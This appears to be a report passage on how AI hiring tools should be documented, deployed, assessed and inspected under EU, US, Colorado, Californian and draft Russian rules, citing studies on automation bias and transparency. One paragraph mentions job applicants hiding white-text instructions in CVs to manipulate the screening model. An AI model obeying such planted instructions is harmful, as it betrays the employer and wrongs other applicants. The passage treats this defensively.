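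An employer recruiting lorry drivers can see from the first sentence that the firm has not tested the tool for that job. The comparison with domestic qualifications shows how much worse the tool does, and the next sentence shows where most of the errors occur.

The employer can also estimate how much time the last instruction will take. If a fifth of its 10,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, and a third of those applicants name them only in another language, the tool will flag about 670 applications a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 56 hours. If 200 of these applicants are qualified, careful reading could prevent about 22 wrongful rejections.

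### Tracing each sentence to a risk or a test

Every factual sentence in the guide should come from the risk model, a test or a design record. The firm can number its risks and tests and keep a table like this one in its technical documentation.

| Statement in the guide | Evidence behind it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| The test covered office jobs in 2026 | The test plan and the record of the sample | The firm starts selling the tool for other jobs |
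| The tool wrongly rejected 5%, compared with 1% | Test results for this version of the tool | The firm retrains the tool or replaces the open model |
| The rate rose to 11% for qualifications named only in another language | The risk model's entry on foreign qualifications, and a breakdown of the test results | The firm adds automatic translation |
| The tool flags these applications | The design record, and a test of the flag | The firm changes the software that reads CVs |
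| The recruiter must read the application without seeing its score | The risk that recruiters trust the ranking too much, and a trial with recruiters | The firm redesigns the recruiters' screen |

The firm should remove any claim it has no evidence for, such as "the tool treats all applicants fairly", from the guide until it has tested the claim. It should also check that each risk remaining in the risk model either appears in the guide or has a recorded reason for being left out. The Act's preamble supports this second check, since it says that the instructions should include the known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks.

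Punzi and colleagues suggest ways to gather evidence about hiring tools in particular. One is an ablation test, in which the developer removes one item from a CV, such as the name of a university, and measures how much the score changes. The result can support a sentence in the guide about what the tool relies on. They also recommend keeping records of model versions, because a supplier may change a model that a firm uses through an API, and the scores may change as a result. The hiring firm avoids this problem because it holds its own copy of the weights.

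### How good existing documentation is

The best evidence comes from two indexes of public disclosure, neither of which covers hiring tools specifically. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

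The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter.

The scores for individual topics are more useful for judging guides. Companies earned 75% of the available points for information about safeguards for customers, including documentation on responsible use, and 69% for their rules on acceptable use. They earned only 32% for information about risks. Four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release, and three published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability test results because these help sales, whereas risk results could expose the companies to lawsuits.

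*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, drawn from public sources and correspondence with the developers. The researchers did not test the agents. Eight of the items concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Only four agents had a system card covering the agent itself rather than just the underlying model.

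Agents for business tasks, the group closest to the hiring tool, did worst, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Some of their developers may privately give customers better documents. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

A firm that builds a hiring tool may have to rely on model cards, which are uneven in quality. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of many cards, which found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models on the Hugging Face platform and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared AI ethics guidelines with actual cards and found that developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability while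 neglecting fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. The firm needs information on fairness most of all, so it will usually have to run its own tests.

All these studies measure what developers disclose. A company could do well in them with a guide that is inaccurate or that nobody reads.

### Whether people follow instructions

Research on consumers suggests that many people won't read a guide. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Most skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed terms under which they would give up their first-born child as payment. Employers have stronger reasons to read a guide than students joining a free service, since they are paying for the tool and can be liable for how they use it. But the manager who reads the guide before buying the tool may not be the person who uses it every day.

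Short, specific warnings can help people use an AI system well. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong had 225 people judge reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds with the help of an AI system. Some participants received descriptions of how the system performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate, both by helping them spot the system's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it performed well.

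This supports the good entry over the poor one, though it is not direct evidence about hiring. Recruiters work under time pressure for months, while participants in an experiment pay attention for an hour or less. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their checklist with users. The hiring firm can make recruiters more likely to heed the warning by showing it next to each flagged application as well as in the guide. It could also measure how often recruiters in a trial open the flagged applications before rejecting them.

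### Whether guides shift the blame

Critics of such guides fear that developers will use them to pass responsibility to customers. A developer can list every failure it can think of, tell users to "verify all outputs", and blame them when something goes wrong. In the hiring case, verifying everything would mean reading all 10,000 applications. At five minutes each, that would take about 833 hours a year, and an employer with that much time to spare would have little need for the tool.

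The two indexes give this suspicion some support. The companies in the transparency index disclosed much more about safeguards for customers than about risks, and Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents often left safety measures to the customer. In one of their examples, a company cannot foresee every way customers will use its agent builder, and the customers cannot inspect the model inside it, so each side can plausibly blame the other.

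Liability rules can make the problem worse. Under the Russian draft, users were liable for unlawful results they obtained by breaking the conditions of use. Operators were not liable for hidden defects, but a defect disclosed in the documentation would hardly have counted as hidden. Disclosing a known defect could therefore have moved its cost from the developer to the operator.

In Colorado, a developer is not liable when a customer uses its system in an unintended way, so it has a reason to define the intended uses narrowly. The law limits this tactic because how the developer marketed, configured and sold the system also counts. If a hiring-software developer's sales staff demonstrate automatic rejection, a line in the guide forbidding it will give the developer little protection. The law also voids contract terms that make one company bear the cost of another's discrimination, except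 where a developer documented its system properly and the customer used it in an unintended way.

The EU addresses this in Article 9, which ranks safeguards so that a warning cannot replace a better design. In the good entry, the software flags the doubtful applications and the recruiter reads them. If the firm could build that flag but only told recruiters to look out for foreign diplomas, it would be shifting its own work and blame onto them.

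The objection is therefore strong against vague guides and much weaker against specific ones. A developer that publishes a measured error rate of 5% takes a risk, because an employer that finds a rate of 20% can hold the developer to the published figure. A warning that the system "may be less accurate for some users" creates almost no such risk. Instructions are also fair only if the customer has the staff, time and information to follow them.

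### Secrets and attackers

Developers also object that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which both the EU Act and Colorado's law protect. The concern is partly reasonable, since a rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company chose its training data. But a guide mainly describes how a system behaves, and a rival would learn very little from "11 of 100" about how the firm built the tool. The more sensitive details can go in the technical documentation, which only regulators see.

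The objection is more serious when the developer of a general-purpose model is dealing with firms that build on it, because those firms sometimes need the sensitive details to explain their own products' errors. Punzi and colleagues favour contracts that give these firms the information they need to comply. A small firm has little power to negotiate such a contract with a large AI company, so standard terms from the AI Office would help. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to companies that value such information.

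A list of weaknesses could also help attackers. Wan and colleagues considered this risk for disclosures about measures against the theft of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies described such measures publicly, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers concluded that disclosure at the level their index requires does little or no harm to security.

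The hiring firm can apply the same principle to applicants who use white text to hide instructions to the model. In the guide, the firm should tell recruiters that some applicants do this and what to do when the tool detects it. The exact wording that fooled the tool in tests belongs in the technical documentation.

If the firm sends the guide to many employers, it should still assume that applicants will eventually see it. This would be welcome for some entries. For example, an applicant who learned that the tool misreads qualifications named only in another language could add an English translation.

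## What the deploying company must do before first use

Before the tool ranks its first real application, the employer must check whether the guide's figures hold for its own applicants, and decide who will supervise the tool and who can stop it. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act makes most of this compulsory from 2 December 2027. The Russian draft of March 2026 had a similar list for operators, but parliament left it out of the law it passed.

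Some employers may be exempt from the EU duties even after that date. Recital 39 of the 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) exempts every unit of a "type and model" if the developer lawfully sold the first unit before the deadline and has not changed the design. An employer that buys the hiring tool in 2029 could therefore be exempt from the new duties if another customer bought the same version in 2027. The steps below are still worth taking because equality law applies to the employer either way.

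### Seven steps

The table matches each step to the European Commission's *Article 26* and to the operator's duties in BGP Litigation's briefing.

| Step | EU Act, Article 26 | Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the use falls within the intended purpose | Follow the instructions for use | No express duty |
| 2. Compare its own data with the test data | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | No express duty |
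| 3. Run an acceptance test | No express duty | Test for unlawful uses |
| 4. Name and train supervisors | Choose people with competence, training, authority and support | Appoint people responsible for safe operation |
| 5. Prepare notices | Inform workers, their representatives and applicants | Tell users the system's purpose and limits |
| 6. Set up an incident log | Keep automatic logs for at least six months; report serious incidents | Keep a record of incidents |
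| 7. Decide who may switch the system off | Suspend use on finding a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use at once on finding a threat to life, health, state security, property or the environment |

The first step is mostly to read the guide carefully. If it covers only office jobs and the employer also hires lorry drivers, the employer should keep the drivers' applications out of the tool or ask the developer for new tests. Some changes to the tool's purpose would also make the employer its developer in law.

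In the second step, the employer recalculates the guide's error rate for its own applicants. In the invented guide, the tool wrongly rejected 5% of qualified applicants with foreign qualifications. That average combines 11% for the third who named the qualification only in a language other than English and 2% for the rest. If two thirds of this employer's foreign-qualified applicants do so, it should expect 8% (⅔ × 11% + ⅓ × 2%). The guide is accurate, but this employer's error rate would be 60% higher than the guide's average. To reduce these errors, the employer could add a box to its application form for the qualification's English name.

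### The acceptance test

An acceptance test checks a product on the buyer's own data before the buyer relies on it. Suppose a fifth of the employer's qualified applicants have foreign qualifications, with the same mix of languages as in the guide. Based on the guide, the tool should wrongly reject about five of 300 qualified applicants (300 × 1.8%). The employer has two recruiters pick out 300 applications from qualified candidates without seeing the tool's scores, and decides before the test to accept the tool if it rejects no more than ten of them.

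This test protects the employer from a very bad tool, but less reliably from a mediocre one. A tool that wrongly rejects 6% would fail 97 times in 100, while one that performs as described in the guide would fail only about one time in 50. But a tool that wrongly rejects 4%, more than twice the rate given in the guide, would still pass about one time in three.

The employer should run the test through its own recruitment software, which the developer may never have seen. That software might garble accented names or hide the flag on doubtful applications.

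A trial on live cases can overturn earlier results. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a model that the city built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Engineers had corrected a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but in a trial on real applications the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

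### People, notices and the off switch

Article 26 requires supervisors to have authority as well as training. A recruiter has little real authority to overrule the tool if her manager judges her by how many applications she clears per hour, so the employer should set aside time for review. The new Article 4, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), already imposes a weaker duty on training. Developers and deploying companies must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

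Article 26 requires an employer to inform affected workers, including staff who apply for promotion, and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A separate paragraph requires it to tell outside applicants that they are subject to the system. Neither paragraph requires the employer to tell either group the system's error rate.

A useful incident log records what happened, which version of the tool was running, how many people it affected and what the employer did. An entry might read: "After an update, the foreign-qualification flag did not appear on 41 applications; a recruiter reread all 41." The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking can count. The employer must then immediately inform the developer, and then the authorities. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank,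 says the European Commission has drafted guidance and a reporting template for such incidents.

The Russian draft's suspension duty did not mention discrimination. An operator that found its ranking biased might have had to log the problem but could have kept using the tool. The EU's suspension duty covers risks to fundamental rights, which makes it much better suited to hiring.

Someone must be able to shut the system down without waiting for a meeting, and the employer needs another way to handle applications while it is off. Reading all 10,000 by hand at five minutes each would take about 16 hours a week over a year. The Russian draft would have let the government require some services that use AI to keep a manual alternative. BGP Litigation warned that companies that had already cut their manual operations would need time to rebuild them.

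### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deploying companies must also assess in writing how their use of a system could affect people's fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 27, which applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The article exempts high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

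The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the developer's guide;
- the arrangements for human supervision;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation must complete the assessment before first use, keep it up to date and notify the regulator of the results. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. Article 27 sets no maximum level of risk, so an organisation that honestly describes a serious risk does not breach the article by using the system.

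The template for the assessment is still a draft. The European Commission is inviting comments on it until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), and the duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

A furniture maker that uses the hiring tool does not have to write this assessment, but a city council with the same tool and the same number of applicants does. Parliament wanted the duty to cover nearly all companies deploying high-risk systems, but negotiators narrowed it in the final Act. One defence of the narrower rule is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights directly binds public bodies, and that private employers already have to assess risks under data protection law. For hiring, I find the distinction hard to justify, because a wrongful rejection harms the applicant equally in both cases.

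The data protection assessment, already in force, is also a partial substitute at best. It is very probably compulsory for a tool that largely decides who gets an interview. But such assessments pay limited attention to other rights, according to an ethics note written for the Commission's research department and reported by Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The note, which is not official EU guidance, recommends rating the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. It rejects a combined score, which could hide a very high risk of discrimination behind a low risk to privacy. A private employer that wants to go further can also use ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase method designed mainly for public authorities.

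### California and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, California has required private employers large enough to be covered by its privacy law to complete a risk assessment before they start using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to privacy, with the stated goal of restricting or stopping the processing if the risks are greater.

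Separate Californian rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. DLA Piper explains that people can opt out of the technology, but a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They would cover an employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications, but not one whose recruiters properly read every application.

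Colorado dropped impact assessments when it repealed its 2024 law. From 1 January 2027, employers there must tell applicants about a hiring tool before using it, explain its role if they are rejected, let them correct wrong data, and offer meaningful human review. The threshold for coverage is lower than California's. According to Morrison Foerster, the tool's output need only be more than a trivial factor in the decision, so involving a recruiter does not exempt the tool.

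Human review after a rejection is manageable if few people ask for it. If the employer rejects 9,800 applicants a year and 5% request a review, reading those 490 applications takes about 41 hours. But these reviews do little for the other 9,310 applicants, some of whom the tool will have wronged in the same way. An advance assessment could protect all 9,800, but only if it leads the employer to change something.

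Colorado legislators removed requirements to test AI tools and maintain internal controls, but employers may do both anyway. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that the new law's liability rules could push companies to do so, since a company accused of discrimination will want to prove that it took care.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

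Most of these laws rely on a person to correct the software. The research gives good reason to doubt that this works by default.

The most relevant experiment is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. People who worked alone, or with an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the AI even though they had a low opinion of its recommendations. Real recruiters may take more care because they are choosing future colleagues, but they also have far more applications to read.

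Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

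A better AI tool can also make the people supervising it perform worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 applications each. Recruiters given the higher-quality AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those given the lower-quality AI.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, however, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child-welfare staff were less likely to follow their software's risk scores when a technical fault had made the scores wrong. The staff had other information about each family, which suggests that recruiters should read an application before they see its score.

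The employer can measure how often recruiters catch wrongly low scores by adding 50 invented applications from strong candidates to the review queue with low scores. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If recruiters pick out 15 of these applications, they catch about 30% of such errors, with a plausible range of roughly 18% to 45%. That would be close to the guess in the risk model that reviewers miss 70%. A manager who expected them to catch nearly everything should postpone the launch.

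### Whether assessments change decisions

There is much less evidence on impact assessments. Nobody appears to have counted how often a completed AI impact assessment led an organisation to change or abandon a system, and there is no record yet of how Article 27 works in practice. The available figures mostly show whether organisations did an assessment. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that 70 Dutch government organisations had 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of those in use.

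A deployer can also complete an assessment and still miss the main problem. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment for its use of live facial recognition was deficient. It found separately that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Amsterdam is a more encouraging case, but the project there ended because of a trial with measured results. An impact assessment is more likely to change a decision if it includes a test that the system can fail and names the person who will stop the launch if the system fails. The six items in Article 27 require neither the test nor the named person.

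### Who should carry the duty

The case for placing duties on the deploying company is that it controls much of what makes a tool harmful, such as recruiters' workload and any later use of the scores. It can also decide not to use the tool.

The argument against placing these duties on the deploying company is that it often cannot examine how the product works. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deploying companies, which often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. In the South Wales case, for example, the software's manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, and the court held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty to check.

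I think that ruling was harsh but right, because a buyer can test how a product behaves without seeing how it works, and can refuse to buy one that it is not allowed to test. The committee's objection is stronger for rare errors and errors that affect small minorities, which a single employer may need several years of data to detect. A developer with 50 customers could detect them within months if each customer sent it totals, so the duty to look for them belongs mainly with the developer.

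## How regulators check compliance

So far, only the firm and the employer have seen the hiring tool's test results. Laws provide four main ways to check such work, often in combination.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Main example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer, which signs a declaration and registers the system | Most listed high-risk uses in the EU, including hiring | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 |
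| Outside certification | An approved body, before sale | Biometric systems in the EU, and AI in some regulated products | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| State approval | Government agencies, before use in state systems | "Trusted" models in the Russian draft of March 2026 | Proposal; parliament left it out of the law |
| Later inspection | Authorities, after release | EU market surveillance; unscheduled inspections in the Russian draft | In force in the EU for duties that already apply; the Russian version was only a proposal |

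Self-assessment is the cheapest and quickest of these, but it relies on a company to find fault with a product it wants to sell. Among the European Union's listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body, according to the preamble of Regulation 2026/1744.

### The hiring tool's conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a developer shows, alone or through an outside body, that its system meets the legal requirements before sale. For the hiring firm, it has seven steps:

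1. **Classify the tool.** Hiring is a listed high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, as a tool that ranks applicants does.
2. **Set up a quality system.** Article 17 requires written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports, and a clear division of responsibility among staff. They should settle, for example, who may release a new version.
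3. **Complete the technical documentation.** The file brings together the risk model, the test results, the guide and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.
4. **Compare the file with the law.** The firm checks each requirement in turn. It also confirms that it developed the tool in the way the file describes.
5. **Sign the declaration.** The firm takes legal responsibility for compliance, adds the CE marking, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
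6. **Register.** The firm enters itself and the tool in a public EU database, with the tool's intended purpose and instructions for use.
7. **Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.** Retraining the tool for a new kind of job could count as one.

The 2026 amendments let small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and require their quality systems only to be proportionate to their size. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, three months before developers' duties apply.

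The fourth step is the hardest. The invented guide gives an error rate of 11% for applicants who name a foreign qualification only in another language. The firm has to decide whether this is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and nobody outside the firm has to agree before the tool goes on sale. The Act allows the engineer who built the tool to be the reviewer, and a company of six people may have nobody else to do it.

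The firm also has to document a product whose main component it did not build. Article 25 requires a written agreement with the model's supplier, which could help. It exempts open-source components other than general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaching the article. This gives the firm an argument for demanding help from the company that published the open model it uses, but it is hard to see how that company could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads the weights.

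### What an outside body adds

The EU calls its approved certifiers "notified bodies". For a biometric system, a notified body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests or run its own, and can ask for access to the model itself if it cannot settle the question any other way. Its certificate lasts at most four years.

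An outsider has less reason than the developer to excuse an 11% error rate. But the developer chooses and pays the notified body, and a body that mostly reads documents can miss a lot. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system. Inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or checked the business records. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or check business records.

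That case involved deliberate fraud, which is hard to catch by reviewing paperwork. A second reader is more useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a test sample without any foreign qualifications. In hiring software, such mistakes are probably more common than fraud.

Self-assessment has a poor record where inspectors rarely check products. Toy makers can usually assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. In 2024, the trade association Toy Industries of Europe reported that 80% of the toys it had bought from third-party sellers on online marketplaces broke EU safety rules. The association's members compete with those sellers, and the sample is weak evidence about toys in ordinary shops, but the finding does show that a CE marking proves very little if nobody checks it.

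The Commission could extend outside certification to hiring tools without a new law, but there may not be enough certifiers. The 2026 amendments temporarily let bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Applicants must specify which technologies they can assess, using a list that has separate codes for generative AI and agents. This is sensible because expertise in X-ray software does not qualify a body to assess language models.

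### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary European technical standards meant to turn the Act's vague terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk, into procedures that engineers can follow. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a developer who follows it complies with the duties it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A developer who uses its own method has to show that the method meets those duties.

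Only one such standard exists for the AI Act, although the Commission asked for a full set in May 2023. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one that August. The rest of the set was still under development on 21 October 2026, and no other standard appears to have followed.

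The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers setting up, running and maintaining a quality system in any sector. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, links it to Article 17.

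For the hiring firm, EN 18286 therefore helps with the second step of the assessment but hardly with the fourth, because a company can follow excellent procedures and still sell a biased tool. The missing standards on data, accuracy and risk management matter much more to applicants.

The gap also affects who checks compliance. The developer of a biometric system may assess its own compliance only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements. Until those exist, it must use a notified body. Finishing the standards would therefore reduce outside checks on some of the most sensitive systems.

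It therefore matters who writes the standards. Much of the drafting happens in committees to which companies can afford to send experts but charities often can't. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is well founded, because how much bias a hiring tool may show is a political decision, even when it appears in an engineering document.

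Others doubt that waiting for standards will solve the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly delayed the deadline. The delay will have achieved little if only one standard is available by December 2027.

### Approval by Russian security agencies

The "trusted" models that the Russian draft of March 2026 required for state systems and some critical infrastructure would have come from a special register. BGP Litigation's briefing lists three conditions for entry:

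- The model meets security requirements set by FSTEC, the agency for technical information protection, and the FSB, the domestic security service.
- The model processes data only in Russia.
- The model meets quality requirements for its sector, set by the relevant ministry, a state corporation or the central bank.

According to KKMP, the government could have extended the requirement to other critical infrastructure. The draft set no common quality standard and did not explain how to prove the quality of a model used in several sectors. A language model that summarised documents for hospitals, banks and railways might have needed three separate approvals.

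State approval has an advantage over a declaration because an agency can block a system before anyone is exposed to it. It also suits threats that a company cannot assess alone, such as foreign espionage. But security agencies look for leaks and sabotage, and a secure hiring tool can still reject every applicant with a career gap. Checks for bias would have depended on the sector's quality requirements, which did not exist yet.

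Under the draft, federal bodies could also start an unscheduled inspection of an operator after release if they found a threat of serious harm to citizens' rights or the state's interests, and they could issue binding orders to fix violations. BGP Litigation's briefing mentions inspections only of operators. In the hiring case, inspectors would have visited the employer, although the developer held the evidence about how the model learned its rankings.

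### Inspection after release in the EU

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities will check most high-risk systems. They can demand the technical documentation, the training data and, in some cases, the source code. If a system breaks the rules, they can order the developer to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If Google sold a hiring tool based on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google, while a national authority would supervise the employer using the tool. The firm in the hiring case built on another developer's model, so a national authority supervises it.

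Under the amendments, AI Office officials overseeing these systems can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's approval where national law requires it. A company that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day (10 billion / 365 × 0.05). The AI Office can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them.

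Strong powers deter companies only if authorities use them often enough. Suppose a national authority inspects 20 of the 1,000 hiring tools on its market each year, and the company that makes one of them has an annual turnover of €4 million. The maximum fine for a company of that size is 3% of turnover, or €120,000. Even if every inspection found the breach and led to the full fine, the expected cost of ignoring the rules would be only €2,400 a year (0.02 × €120,000). That is much less than the €20,000 cost of testing 3,000 applications, which takes 500 hours of recruiters' time at €40 an hour.

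For small developers, the power to remove a product matters much more than the fine. If the tool is the firm's only product and a withdrawal order costs it a year's sales of €4 million, a 2% chance of that order means an expected loss of €80,000. Authorities can also raise that chance by following up complaints instead of picking companies at random.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

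The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, including by access to the source code;
- ask the developer to reduce a serious risk;
- restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it;
- fine the developer.

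A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't need permission to release the model.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to use its full range of powers, up to removing a model from the market. So far, the Commission's inquiry into harm during testing has consisted of requests for information.

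An official who receives a table of test results cannot tell whether the company left out the worst ones. Repeating even a few of the tests would make it much riskier for the company to omit results. Private auditors embedded in the companies could also check such claims.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to Marcelin. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code can help a developer show compliance, but it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

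### Who may stop a release in the United States

In the United States, no federal law requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. The California and New York laws on frontier models rely on published frameworks and reports. The current dispute is about whether the federal government should be able to block a model, and what it would have to prove to do so.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety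 advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The word "imminent" makes the standard very hard to meet. A model that explains how to make a pathogen could be dangerous for years before anyone could identify a particular attack about to happen. The government would also have to prove its case, perhaps within days of a planned release, with evidence that the developer mostly holds.

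But a court's involvement is important because an administration that could block models on its own might target companies whose chatbots gave answers it disliked. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy shows that federal officials already take an interest in those answers.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, takes the stricter approach. It would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. This puts the burden on the developer, which has the evidence, but an understaffed agency could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

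Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the leaked bill in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A power over training would let the government act before there is a dangerous model to steal or leak. But officials would have to judge a model they could not test, relying on forecasts and results from earlier models.

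David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection has some merit, because a laboratory that already pays for evaluators gains when the law forces its rivals to do the same. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but they run established companies too. The objection is weaker against rules that cover only frontier laboratories, since few start-ups can afford to train frontier models, and it doesn't show that the risks are imaginary.

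Letting an agency briefly delay a release, but requiring a judge to confirm the delay within a few weeks, would answer much of the criticism from both sides. The government could act before the release, and the company would soon get a hearing. The EU's system is partly similar, since the Commission can restrict a model without going to court first and the developer can then challenge the decision.

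### What failure costs

| Law | Failure | Cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of high-risk duties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Enacted; applies with the high-risk duties |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties for general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | False or misleading information to authorities | Up to €7.5 million or 1% | In force |
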